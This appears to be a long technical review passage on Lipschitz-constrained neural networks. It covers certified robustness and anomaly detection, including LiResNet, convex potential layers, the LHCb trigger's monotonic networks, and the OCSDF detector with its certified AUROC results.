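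Convolutional networks usually shrink an image by computing a convolution and keeping every second pixel. A row of pixels with values 1, 0, 1, 0 then becomes 1, 1, the same as a uniformly white row. Fine detail disappears, but coarse structure can survive. Smith and colleagues therefore proved a weaker result about blurred versions of the images. If g is α-Lipschitz with α below 1, and two images differ mainly in coarse structure, the distance between their blurred versions after a block is at least 1 − α times the distance before it. For the result to cover a whole network, the condition on the difference must hold at every layer, which they could not show.

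They then trained residual networks on three image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10), with limits from 0.9 to 9 and with no limit. For pairs of test images, they checked whether the branch g shrank the distance between the blurred versions, as the proof requires. With limits below 1, every pair passed in every block. This is weak evidence, because a branch with such a limit passes their batch version of the check by definition. The looser limits are more informative. In the first block of the MNIST networks, 69% of pairs passed at a limit of 3, 55% at a limit of 6 and 60% with no limit. On CIFAR-10, every pair passed in every block, even without a limit.

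Trained networks often preserve coarse distances between natural images, but on CIFAR-10 they do so whether or not they are constrained. The theorem cannot explain most of these cases, because its condition on coarse structure held for 66 to 86% of the original images but for as few as 17% after some blocks.

Natural pairs are also weak evidence about the worst case. Smith and colleagues searched for the worst case by changing an image in small random steps chosen to leave its features almost unmoved. On CIFAR-10 they moved images by a Euclidean distance of 4.47. The features moved by 0.89 on average in networks with a limit of 0.9, and by 0.71 with a limit of 6, so the tighter constraint made collapse somewhat harder to produce. When they allowed only coarse changes, which the features should in theory preserve, the features moved even less, by 0.63 and 0.50 respectively. Filtering out fine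 detail after every block stopped the search from finding such coarse changes, but greatly reduced accuracy.

Detection did not clearly improve either. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of other objects, as the anomalies, the AUROC was 86.9% at a limit of 0.9 and 90.2% with no limit. With photographs of house numbers as the anomalies, it was 93.5% and 95.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. With FashionMNIST as the normal data and MNIST as the anomalies, it was 98.8% and 98.3%. All these networks had residual blocks, so the comparison tests the effect of the limit on g, not the effect of the identity term.

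### Keeping the identity without raising L

A certificate depends on the upper factor, which can be lowered without removing the identity term. The simplest way is to average the input x with g(x). If g is 1-Lipschitz, the block (x + g(x))/2 has a constant of at most (1 + 1)/2 = 1. But the block also halves any input change that leaves g(x) unchanged, and ten such blocks in a row reduce the change to 1/1,024 of its size if g's output stays unchanged in each. As with constrained ReLU layers, the certificate remains valid but the margins can shrink.

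The convex potential layer, which Meunier and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this halving. Brau and colleagues give it as

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖₂²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU. The branch can have a constant of 2, so the triangle inequality would allow the whole layer a constant of 3. Its Jacobian shows that the true limit is 1.

At almost every input, ReLU multiplies each entry of Wx + b by either 1 or 0. Let D be the diagonal matrix of these multipliers. Then the Jacobian is

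J = I − (2/‖W‖₂²) WᵀDW.

This matrix is symmetric, so its spectral norm is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. For a vector v of length 1, vᵀWᵀDWv is the sum of the squares of the entries of Wv that ReLU lets through, so it lies between 0 and ‖Wv‖², which is at most ‖W‖₂². So vᵀJv lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. The eigenvalues of J lie in the same range, so J does not lengthen any vector. Because f is continuous and made of finitely many linear pieces, this bound also holds for inputs on different pieces, and f is 1-Lipschitz.

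The layer gets its name because Wᵀσ(Wx + b) is the gradient of a convex function, ½‖σ(Wx + b)‖². The layer takes one gradient descent step on this function, and 2/‖W‖₂² is the largest step size guaranteed not to increase the distance between any two inputs.

With W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. Apart from the sign, this is the absolute value function, which constrained plain ReLU networks cannot represent. The layer sends x and −x to the same output, so it has no positive lower bound on how much it scales distances, and features can collapse. Replacing the 2 with a number c below 1 restores the lower bound, because the eigenvalues of J then lie between 1 − c and 1 and every layer scales distances by a factor in that range. With c = 0.5, ten layers scale distances by a factor between 0.001 and 1, whereas ten ordinary residual blocks with α = 0.5 can scale them by anything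 from 0.001 to 57.7.

The layer is more sensitive than an ordinary one to errors in the spectral norm, because it divides by the square of the norm and multiplies by 2. The underestimate of 1.581 for a true norm of 1.618, which left an ordinary layer at 1.023, can put the convex potential layer at 1.094, and ten of them at 2.47. SLL, a variant that Araujo and colleagues published in 2023, needs no such estimate. Its formula is

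f(x) = x − 2θD(θ)⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b),

where D(θ) contains the same row sums of absolute values that almost-orthogonal layers use. Those sums guarantee that θD(θ)^(−1/2) has a spectral norm of at most 1, and the proof then goes through as before.

The absolute value is one example of a general result. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a compact (closed and bounded) set as closely as desired. The identity term therefore removes the weakness of constrained ReLU networks, which means that ReLU alone does not cause it.

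The theorem covers networks that output a single number, such as an anomaly score, but not networks that output many features. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for vector outputs. They caution that the corresponding theorem for GroupSort networks applies to the ℓ∞ norm and does not transfer directly to Euclidean certificates. Theorems of this kind show that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small or that training will find it.

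### A linear residual block

Hu and colleagues avoided the loose factor 1 + α in a different way. In their architecture, LiResNet, the branch is a single convolution with no activation, so the block x + Conv(x) is linear. Adding 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself turns the block into one convolution, and a program can compute the spectral norm of that convolution directly. If Conv(x) = −0.5x, for example, the combined norm is 0.5, while the triangle inequality would give 1.5. Activations between the blocks provide the nonlinearity.

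Hu and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier with the same loss function and number of channels. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each classified correctly with a certified Euclidean radius of at least 36/255, or 0.141.

| Blocks | Plain convolutional network | Ordinary residual network | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
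| 18 | training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

With six blocks, the ordinary residual network did worse than a network without an identity term, as the loose bound would suggest. Only LiResNet improved with depth. A plain convolution can compute anything a linear residual block can, so LiResNet's advantage must come mostly from easier training.

LiResNet also outperforms larger networks built from the nonlinear layers. The largest published networks with convex potential and SLL layers have 236 million parameters each, and certify 64.4% and 65.8% of the same test images. A LiResNet with 49 million parameters certifies 66.9%. When Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into this smaller network, the figure fell to 59.5%, which suggests that much of the larger SLL network's result comes from its size.

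The method also scales to ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories. LiResNet classified 45.6% of images correctly and certified 35.0% at the same radius, and checking all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. However, Hu and colleagues estimate the norms by power iteration, so a strict certificate would still need a final check by Gram iteration or a similar method.

### A monotonic score in the LHCb trigger

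An identity term can also force a score to rise with a chosen input. The LHCb experiment uses this property in its trigger, which selects particle collisions in real time. The trigger reduces a data stream from 4 terabytes per second to 10 gigabytes per second and permanently discards the rest. Its networks are supervised selectors trained on simulated examples of both interesting decays and background, not anomaly detectors. But they are deployed with a known Lipschitz constant, and the physicists particularly want them to keep outliers.

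Kitouni and colleagues start from a network g whose partial derivatives all lie between −λ and λ. They choose a set I of features that should always raise the score, and define

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ, summing over i in I.

The partial derivative of f with respect to each chosen feature then lies between 0 and 2λ, so raising such a feature cannot lower the score. The other partial derivatives stay between −λ and λ. The Lipschitz constant in the ℓ1 norm is the largest absolute value of any partial derivative, so the added term can raise it from λ to 2λ.

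In the LHCb model, λ is 2, so the Lipschitz bound on f is 4. A score 1.2 units above the threshold therefore has a certified ℓ1 radius of 0.3, half of what g alone would give. The certificate is much stronger for increases in the chosen features, because no such increase, however large, can turn a selected candidate into a rejected one.

The construction depends on the ℓ1 norm because that norm limits each partial derivative separately. A Euclidean limit of λ on g would also make f monotonic, but it limits the derivatives jointly. If one derivative of g reached −λ, all the others would have to be zero, so f could never be flat in two chosen features at once.

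The physicists wanted monotonicity because a long distance between the collision and the decay is a sign of an interesting event. Particles containing a beauty or charm quark typically travel about a centimetre before they decay. At the largest distances, however, background dominates the training data, so an unconstrained network learned to reject candidates with such distant decays. It would also have rejected any unknown particle with a long lifetime. The monotonic network selected decays almost equally well at all lifetimes above a few picoseconds, but lost a few per cent of the signal overall. Kitouni and colleagues also report that it runs four times faster than the decision trees it replaced.

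In *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) describe two more networks of this kind in the trigger's second stage. They rescale all features to a similar range and choose λ with the detector's measurement errors in mind, so that shifting an input within its normal resolution cannot change the score much. The perturbation budget comes from the detector's known precision rather than from an assumed attacker.

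One of the networks was tested on a simulated decay absent from its training data. It kept more of the candidates with long flight distances than an unconstrained network of the same size, and performed about equally well on the rest. Its efficiency still fell at the longest distances, because its score is monotonic in only four of its nine features and the other five can resemble background there.

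## Learning the distance to normal data with a 1-Lipschitz network

A 1-Lipschitz network gives valid certificates whatever its weights are, but the certified radii are large only if training spreads the scores far apart. To do this, training needs examples to contrast with the normal data. Real anomalies are rarely available, so two detectors use artificial ones, called negatives. The older detector only encourages a Lipschitz constant near 1, while the newer one builds the constraint into the network and learns a score that approximates the distance to the normal data.

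### The Lipschitz anomaly discriminator

Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy (2019), in *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators*, introduced the Lipschitz anomaly discriminator (LAD), which makes its negatives by corrupting the training data. For images, it shuffles 4 × 4 patches into random order. A network s then learns to give low scores to normal data and high scores to the corrupted copies by minimizing

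E_normal[s(x)] − E_corrupted[s(x)] + 10 E_between[(‖∇s(x)‖ − 1)²],

where E denotes an average and ∇s is the gradient of the score with respect to the input.

The first two terms can be interpreted using the Wasserstein distance between the normal and the corrupted data, which is the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, this distance equals the largest gap in average score that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the two distributions. For example, if every normal reading is 0 and every corrupted one is 3, the Wasserstein distance is 3, and the score s(x) = x produces a gap of that size.

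The duality requires s to be 1-Lipschitz, but LAD enforces this only through the third term, which penalizes slopes other than 1 at points sampled on straight lines between a normal example and a corrupted one. A penalty at sampled points sets no hard bound on the Lipschitz constant, so LAD gives no certified radius. Coiffier and Béthune (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields*, saw the same problem when they trained a network with a similar penalty to compute distances to the outline of a dolphin. The penalty made the slope steadier, but the slope still exceeded 1 in places.

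Tong and colleagues mainly wanted a detector that tolerates anomalies hidden in its training data. Suppose a fraction γ of the training data are anomalies, and the corrupted copies happen to follow the same distribution as these anomalies. The first two terms then become

(1 − γ)E_normal[s] + γE_anomalous[s] − E_anomalous[s] = (1 − γ)(E_normal[s] − E_anomalous[s]).

Contamination only multiplies the objective by a constant, so the best 1-Lipschitz score is the same as for clean data. However, contamination can change the scores of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and uses the reproduction error as the anomaly score. The autoencoder can learn to reproduce the hidden anomalies too, and it then gives similar anomalies low scores.

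In the main experiment, Tong and colleagues treated each MNIST digit in turn as normal and mixed other digits into the training set. The table gives the mean AUROC over the ten digits, in per cent. The local outlier factor compares the density of data around an input with the density around its neighbours. An isolation forest measures how quickly random splits of the data isolate the input.

| Contamination | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
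|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 94.0 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 90.1 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 96.5 | 92.5 | 86.8 | 83.2 |
| Local outlier factor | 97.3 | 95.8 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Isolation forest | 85.3 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| LAD with autoencoder | 98.1 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 91.2 |

LAD scored lower than the autoencoder on clean data but 6.9 points higher at 10% contamination. The isolation forest's score fell even less than LAD's, but it started much lower. The hidden anomalies here were whole digits and the negatives were shuffled patches, so the calculation above does not strictly apply, and LAD's tolerance is an empirical result. In a test on the laboratory values of HIV-positive veterans, with very high creatinine as the anomaly, 0.3% contamination severely degraded the competing deep detectors, while LAD tolerated up to 3%.

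### The signed distance function

Béthune and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard constraint in their detector, One Class Signed Distance Function (OCSDF). The network has orthogonal weight matrices and GroupSort activations, and its training objective has a known geometric solution. Let X be the set in which the normal data lie. The signed distance function is

S(x) = the distance from x to the boundary of X, if x is in X,
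S(x) = minus that distance, otherwise.

S is a normality score, so the anomaly score is −S. If X is a disc of radius 1 around the origin, S(x) = 1 − ‖x‖. The point (3, 4) is at distance 5 from the origin, so S = −4 there.

The gradient of S has length 1 almost everywhere. The exceptions are points with several nearest boundary points, such as the centre of the disc, where S has a ridge or peak and no gradient. A step of length t towards the nearest boundary point changes the distance by t, and by the triangle inequality no step of length t can change it by more, so S is 1-Lipschitz and as steep as a 1-Lipschitz function can be.

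The set X may have no interior. Natural images, for instance, probably lie close to a thin, curved surface in the space of possible pixel values. In that case, every normal input is on the boundary of X, so S is zero on all of them and −S is the distance to the normal data.

### The hinge Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss

OCSDF trains its network f with a loss that Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, designed for 1-Lipschitz classifiers. With the label y = 1 for normal examples and y = −1 for negatives, the hinge Kantorovich-Rubinstein (HKR) loss is

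λ max(0, m − y f(x)) − y f(x).

Training minimizes the average loss over normal examples plus the average loss over negatives. Minimizing the term −y f(x) raises normal scores and lowers negative ones, which widens the same average gap as in LAD. The hinge term, weighted by λ, penalizes any example whose score is on the wrong side of zero or closer to zero than the margin m.

Each term alone has a weakness. Suppose that 60% of normal readings equal 1 and 40% equal 3, while 40% of the negatives equal 2 and 60% equal 4. With λ = 0, the best 1-Lipschitz function is f(x) = c − x for any constant c, which has an average gap of 1.4. No threshold on this score separates the two groups, because the normal reading 3 scores lower than the negative 2. A zigzag function that equals 0.5 at the normal readings and −0.5 at the negatives separates them, but its average gap is only 1.

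Adding the hinge term makes the zigzag better than the straight line if λ is large enough. With m = 0.5, the zigzag has a hinge loss of zero and the straight line has at least 0.8. Their total losses are then −1 and at least −1.4 + 0.8λ, so the zigzag is better once λ exceeds 0.5. Serrurier and colleagues found that the gap term alone gave overlapping scores on two interleaved crescents of points, although these classes are easy to separate. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) proved in *Pay attention to your loss* that for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, every function that maximizes the average gap has an error rate close to 50% with its threshold at zero.

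The hinge term alone has the opposite weakness, because it stops having any effect once a score passes the margin. Serrurier and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture to detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Adding the gap term to the hinge term, which gives the HKR loss, lowered accuracy on clean images from 97.2% to 96.1%. It made almost no difference under a PGD attack of Euclidean size 2 (88.7% without it and 88.8% with it), but at size 5 it raised accuracy from 34.9% to 69.8%.

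### What the minimizer computes

The main theorem of Béthune and colleagues says that the 1-Lipschitz function with the lowest HKR loss is the signed distance function plus the margin:

f*(x) = S(x) + m for every normal input and every negative.

It assumes that the negatives lie at least 2m from the normal data and that every region of a bounded domain B beyond that distance has some chance of producing one.

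If the hinge loss is zero, then f ≥ m on the normal data and f ≤ −m on the negatives. An edge point of the normal set is 2m from the nearest negative, and a 1-Lipschitz function can rise by at most 2m over that distance, so f must equal m at the edge. It follows that f is at most m + d at depth d inside the normal set and at least m − d at distance d outside it. The gap term is lowest when f reaches these limits everywhere, as the 1-Lipschitz function S + m does. With the threshold at f = 0, the detector raises no alarm for anything within distance m of the normal data.

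The published theorem allows any λ above zero, but it can fail when λ is small. If all readings lie between 1 and 4, the four readings above meet every assumption of the theorem with m = 0.5, and the zigzag is S + m. Yet the straight line has a lower loss when λ is below 0.5. Coiffier and Béthune later proved a version that explicitly requires a hinge loss of zero, and they note that λ must be large in practice. Their version excludes from the training data a shell that extends a distance m on either side of the boundary. The minimizer then equals S outside the shell and differs from S by at most 2m inside it. OCSDF uses λ = 100 on toy and tabular data, 200 on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, which is broadly consistent with the stricter version.

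### Generating the negatives

OCSDF begins with negatives drawn uniformly from B. For tabular data, B is a cube with sides of ten standard deviations. If the normal data filled a cube with sides of two standard deviations, a random negative would land inside it 4% of the time in two dimensions, but only once in ten million draws in ten dimensions. Random negatives in high dimensions are therefore almost never mislabelled, but almost none are close enough to the normal data to help locate its boundary.

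The algorithm therefore moves them towards the boundary of the current network. It uses a step from the Newton-Raphson method, which finds where a function reaches a given value by following its slope as if it were a straight line. The target is the contour f = −m, where the theorem places the nearest negatives, and the full displacement of a point z is

δ = −((f(z) + m) / ‖∇f(z)‖²) ∇f(z).

Suppose m = 0.05 and a half-trained network gives the point z = (3, 4) a score of −2.05 with gradient (−0.48, −0.64). The squared length of the gradient is 0.64 and f(z) + m is −2, so δ = (2/0.64)(−0.48, −0.64) = (−1.5, −2). This step moves the point to (1.5, 2), where the linear estimate of the score is −2.05 + 0.72 + 1.28 = −0.05, the intended value of −m. A GroupSort network is piecewise linear, so the estimate is exact if the whole step stays within one piece.

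The algorithm moves each negative toward the contour in T small steps. It draws a random rate η between 0 and 1 for each negative, and each step covers a fraction η/T of the remaining displacement. If a step takes the point outside B, the algorithm moves it back into B. With T = 4 and η = 0.5, the first step takes (3, 4) to (2.81, 3.75), and the fourth ends at (2.38, 3.17) if the score is linear along the path. Because the rate is random, the negatives spread along the path and do not all gather at the contour.

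By the same calculation, few negatives reach the contour. Even with η = 1, four steps cover only 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% of the distance, and the 16 or 32 steps used for images cover 64%. For images, the negatives start from random noise, far from any normal image, so this can leave a wide band around the normal data with hardly any negatives in it. Within that band, the score depends mainly on the Lipschitz limit.

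Training alternates between updating the network on normal examples and the current negatives, and generating new negatives from the updated network. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the negatives satisfy the theorem's assumption and the network fully minimizes the loss in each round, the next negatives also satisfy the assumption. Full minimization takes a lot of computation, so their tabular and image experiments use a "lazy" version with a fixed number of weight updates per round. The first 5 to 10 passes through the data use only uniform negatives. The researchers acknowledge that the lazy version loses the theorem's guarantees and can make training oscillate.

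### The toy comparison

Béthune and colleagues compared OCSDF with an unconstrained network of the same size on toy data. The unconstrained network used ReLU and the usual binary cross-entropy loss, and trained against the same kind of negatives. Its slope was 27 on a single cloud of points, 259 on two crescents and 1,421 on two compact blobs. OCSDF's slope cannot exceed 1, and its scores approximated the signed distance.

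The cross-entropy loss explains much of the growth. For a correctly classified example, the loss equals log(1 + e^(−|f(x)|)), which is 0.31 for a score of magnitude 1 and 0.00005 for a score of magnitude 10. Once the network separates the two groups, multiplying all its outputs by ten lowers the loss further and makes every slope ten times steeper. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot keep scaling its outputs this way, because the distances between the data points limit its scores.

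The two networks differed in loss, activation and optimizer as well as in the constraint, so the comparison does not isolate the constraint's effect. Training an unconstrained network with the HKR loss would not isolate it either, because the loss term −y f(x) has no lower bound without a limit on the network's slope, and training diverges.

### Why a distance gives a large certificate

A certified radius is often smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, but the two are equal if the score is the signed distance function and the threshold is zero. For the disc of radius 1, the point (3, 4) has a certified radius of 4, and a perturbation of size 4 towards the origin moves it to (0.6, 0.8), exactly on the boundary. *Pay attention to your loss* proves the corresponding result for classifiers, that among all 1-Lipschitz functions with the lowest possible error rate, the signed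 distance function of the best boundary gives the largest certificates.

A flatter score with the same boundary gives smaller certified radii. If a network's slope were 0.8 all the way from (3, 4) to the disc, the score at (3, 4) would be −3.2 and the certified radius 3.2. The operator could recover the full distance of 4 by dividing by L = 0.8, but only if the slope were at most 0.8 everywhere. This is why it matters that the gradient has length 1 everywhere and not just at most 1.

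The theorem also limits the certificates of normal inputs. If the normal data have no interior, S is zero on all of them and f* equals m, so with the threshold at f = 0 every normal input has a certified radius of exactly m. A larger margin increases that radius, but the detector then also accepts anomalies farther from the normal data.

### Poor negatives and imperfect fits

Even a badly trained 1-Lipschitz network never overestimates the distance to its own boundary, though it can underestimate it. Coiffier and Béthune tested this on a three-dimensional model of a handle by comparing the outputs of several networks with the true distance to each network's own boundary at 100,000 random points. All the networks except the 1-Lipschitz one sometimes overestimated the distance. But the guarantee applies only to the boundary the network has learned, which may be far from the edge of the normal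 data.

The margin m affects how well the network can fit that edge. In Coiffier and Béthune's experiments with curves and surfaces, a large m blurred the shape, while a very small one made training unstable. Values around 0.01 worked well for shapes scaled to fit in a box of side 1. According to a bound they cite, the capacity a network needs can grow as (1/m)ⁿ in n dimensions. Halving the margin would then require four times the capacity in two dimensions and about a thousand times in ten.

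A poor fit can also place negatives inside the normal data. Béthune and colleagues argue that a Newton-Raphson step cannot overshoot into the normal data, but their argument assumes a gradient of length 1. Suppose the slope at (3, 4) were 0.4 instead of 0.8, with the same score and direction. The full displacement would be (−3, −4), which would move the point to the origin, the centre of the normal disc, while still labelling it a negative. Small steps reduce this risk because the algorithm recomputes the gradient at each step. The researchers also assume that normal examples are much denser than random points wherever normal data occur, so the normal examples outweigh a few mislabelled negatives.

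Negatives that resemble no real anomaly are a more basic problem, which also affects LAD. If a score is 1-Lipschitz, replacing the negatives with real anomalies changes the average score by at most the Wasserstein distance between the two. Suppose the negatives score 10 units above normal data on average, but are at a Wasserstein distance of 9 from the real anomalies. The real anomalies are then guaranteed to score at least 1 unit above normal data on average. At a distance of 10 or more, there is no guarantee that they score higher. For example, learning to separate cats from random noise may not help to separate cats from dogs, and OCSDF's AUROC on cats versus dogs barely exceeded 55%. Béthune and colleagues attribute this partly to the Euclidean distance, which poorly measures how much two photographs differ in content.

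For images, the hard Lipschitz bound is not strictly guaranteed. OCSDF takes its convolutional layers from a library developed by Serrurier and colleagues, which normalizes the rearranged kernel and then divides by a correction factor. They state that this factor is not a strict upper bound. For a 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 image with zero padding, their formula gives 2.94. A kernel with nine equal weights of 1/3 has a true norm of 2.98 on such an image, so the corrected layer can stretch some changes by a factor of 1.015. OCSDF's image network has eleven convolutional layers, and these excesses can multiply across them. The dense networks for toy and tabular data do not have this problem.

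## Certified AUROC and certified alarm thresholds

A certified radius applies to one input, but comparing detectors requires a figure for a whole test set. Béthune and colleagues proposed certified AUROC for this purpose and reported it for OCSDF. A deployed detector also has a fixed threshold, and the Lipschitz bound on how much a perturbation can change the score determines how far the operator must raise that threshold to limit false alarms during an attack.

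### Closing the gap from both sides

Draw one normal input at random, with anomaly score a, and one anomaly, with score b. The AUROC is the probability that b > a. An attacker with perturbation budget ε can raise a to at most a + Lε and lower b to at least b − Lε. The anomaly still ranks higher if b − Lε > a + Lε, which gives

certified AUROC(ε) = P(b − a > 2Lε).

For a 1-Lipschitz score, certified AUROC is the share of normal-anomaly pairs in which the anomaly scores more than 2ε higher than the normal input. Suppose three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and three anomalies score 0.7, 1.6 and 2.5. The table gives b − a, the anomaly's score minus the normal input's score, for all nine pairs.

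| | Normal, 0.1 | Normal, 0.4 | Normal, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Anomaly, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Anomaly, 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Eight of the nine gaps are positive, so the clean AUROC is 88.9%. With ε = 0.25 the gap must exceed 0.5, and seven pairs pass, so the certified AUROC is 77.8%. It falls to 55.6% (five pairs) with ε = 0.5 and to 22.2% (two pairs) with ε = 1. Subtracting 2Lε from every anomaly's score and computing the AUROC as usual gives the same results, so the certified AUROC takes no more computation than the ordinary one.

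Certified AUROC is a lower bound on the AUROC under attack, so a value below 50% does not mean that an attack can push the detector below chance. Such a bound is useless as a guarantee, however, because a detector that ignores its input and outputs random numbers has an expected AUROC of 50% under any attack.

The factor of 2 assumes that the attacker alters both normal inputs and anomalies. If the attacker alters only anomalies, the normal scores don't change and the gap shrinks by at most Lε. The certified AUROC for this attack at size ε therefore equals the certified AUROC for the two-sided attack at size ε/2.

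### A sign error in the published formula

Béthune and colleagues write the bound in terms of a normality score. Let F₀(t) be the share of anomalies with a normality score of at most t, and let p₁ be the probability density of the normal inputs' scores. The clean AUROC is then ∫F₀(t)p₁(t)dt. An attack lowers the normal scores by up to ε, which turns p₁(t) into p₁(t + ε), and raises the anomalies' scores, which turns F₀(t) into F₀(t − ε). Substituting t + ε for t gives

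certified AUROC(ε) = ∫F₀(t)p₁(t + 2ε)dt.

The published formula has p₁(t − 2ε) instead. The minus sign moves the normal scores up by 2ε, away from the anomalies, so the supposed bound rises with the size of the attack. For the nine pairs above and ε = 0.25, it would count every gap greater than −0.5 and return 100%, which is higher than the clean AUROC. The error is in the proof, which correctly describes an attack that brings the scores together but then uses F(t + ε) and p₁(t − ε), which move them apart. The conference proceedings version, *Robust One Class Classification using Signed Distance Function*, has the same sign.

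The error probably does not affect the published results. The certified figures fall as ε grows, which the printed formula cannot produce, so the researchers' code must have shifted the scores in the right direction.

The statement of the result also mistakenly defines F₀ and p₁ by the sign of the network's output. Under that definition, every "normal" score would exceed every "anomalous" one, so the clean AUROC would always be 100%. The proof uses the true labels, as the derivation requires.

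### OCSDF on digits and photographs

Béthune and colleagues trained a separate OCSDF detector for each of the ten classes in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, using only images of that class. They tested whether each detector could tell about 1,000 new images of its class from about 9,000 images of the other nine. The table gives the mean over the ten classes and results for some individual classes, in per cent. The radii are Euclidean.

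| Normal class | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 36/255 | 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mean | 95.5 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 78.4 | 57.5 |
| Digit 1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 96.2 |
| Digit 7 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 95.6 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Digit 5 | 93.9 | 89.0 | 81.6 | 54.0 | 15.6 |
| Digit 2 | 90.6 | 85.3 | 78.2 | 53.1 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10, mean | 57.4 | 53.1 | 48.8 | 38.4 | 22.5 |
| Ship | 68.6 | 64.6 | 60.4 | 49.3 | 29.8 |
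| Cat | 58.8 | 54.6 | 50.3 | 40.0 | 24.4 |
| Deer | 49.4 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 32.2 | 18.8 |

The mean certified AUROC on MNIST at 72/255 is 57.5%, but the digits fall into two groups. Six have certified AUROCs between 68.9% and 96.2% at that radius, and the other four (2, 3, 5 and 8) have between 14.1% and 26.9%. Clean AUROC predicts a digit's group poorly. Digits 5 and 7 are 3.2 points apart on clean images and 65.6 points apart at 72/255, because clean AUROC does not measure how wide the gaps between scores are. Certified results also vary more between training runs than clean results do. For digit 8, the standard deviation is 2.6 points on clean images and 15.9 points at 36/255.

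On CIFAR-10, as on cats versus dogs, the detector is not very accurate even without an attack, and its AUROC for deer and horses is just below chance. At a radius of 16/255, the mean certified AUROC is below 50%, and only four of the ten classes exceed 50%. If the attacker only hides anomalies, the 8/255 column applies to a radius of 16/255, and the mean is 53.1%, barely better than chance.

Detectors without certificates do about as well as certified ones on clean digits and better on clean photographs. The comparison includes Deep SVDD, an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data using a measure of similarity between inputs.

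| Clean AUROC, mean of ten classes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| OCSDF | 95.5% | 57.4% |
| Deep SVDD | 94.8% | 64.8% |
| One-class support vector machine | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| Isolation forest | 92.3% | 55.4% |

The Deep SVDD figures are uncertain. When Béthune and colleagues ran Deep SVDD on MNIST themselves, they got a mean of 79.8% with the settings in the original article, 88.6% with its authors' public code, and 94.0% when they kept only the best runs. OCSDF's small lead on MNIST would be larger against most of these results. On CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues raised OCSDF's clean mean to 62.1% by choosing a different margin for each class, but they left this result out of the main comparison because choosing the margins requires anomalies to tune on.

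All these figures date from 2023, and no other group appears to have published a replication. They also rely on image networks whose Lipschitz constant may slightly exceed 1. If the constant were 1.1, the results for 16/255 would hold only up to 14.5/255.

### How small these radii are

A certified radius of 8/255 is a Euclidean distance, so it is not directly comparable to the 8/255 in attack tests such as PatchGuard's, which is an ℓ∞ budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change within that ℓ∞ budget can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, so a Euclidean certificate would need a radius of 443/255 to cover it. OCSDF's largest certified radius is 72/255, or 0.28, about a sixth of that.

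A Euclidean change of 72/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each of its 3,072 values by 1.3/255, and a change of 16/255 alters each by only 0.29/255. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps of 1/255, so an attacker who edits the file cannot change a value by 0.29/255. With a budget of 16/255, the attacker could instead alter 256 values by one step each, since √256 = 16. The certificate also covers larger changes to fewer values, such as a change of 16/255 to a single value.

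The MNIST radii may be half as large as they appear. Béthune and colleagues rescaled the MNIST images so that brightness runs from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, which doubles every distance. They state that the CIFAR-10 certificates account for rescaling, but do not say whether the MNIST certificates do. If the MNIST certificates do not, a radius of 72/255 would correspond to 36/255 on the usual scale.

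### Certificates and actual attacks

Béthune and colleagues also attacked OCSDF and Deep SVDD with a Euclidean version of PGD, using three random starting points. The table compares the resulting mean AUROCs, in per cent, with OCSDF's certified AUROCs.

| Radius | MNIST: OCSDF certified | OCSDF attacked | Deep SVDD attacked | CIFAR-10: OCSDF certified | OCSDF attacked | Deep SVDD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
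| 8/255 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 90.2 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 54.4 |
| 16/255 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 89.7 | 48.8 | 58.2 | 46.5 |
| 36/255 | 78.4 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 38.4 | 56.7 | 28.4 |
| 72/255 | 57.5 | 89.8 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 53.9 | 9.2 |
| 144/255 | – | 83.1 | 74.1 | – | 48.4 | 0.7 |
| 255/255 | – | 68.2 | 61.9 | – | 39.8 | 0.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack almost completely destroys Deep SVDD's ranking, while OCSDF degrades slowly. On MNIST, the difference is much smaller. OCSDF loses 25.0 points between the weakest and strongest attacks, and Deep SVDD loses 28.3, even though nothing limits Deep SVDD's Lipschitz constant. Most of OCSDF's advantage on MNIST comes from its higher starting score.

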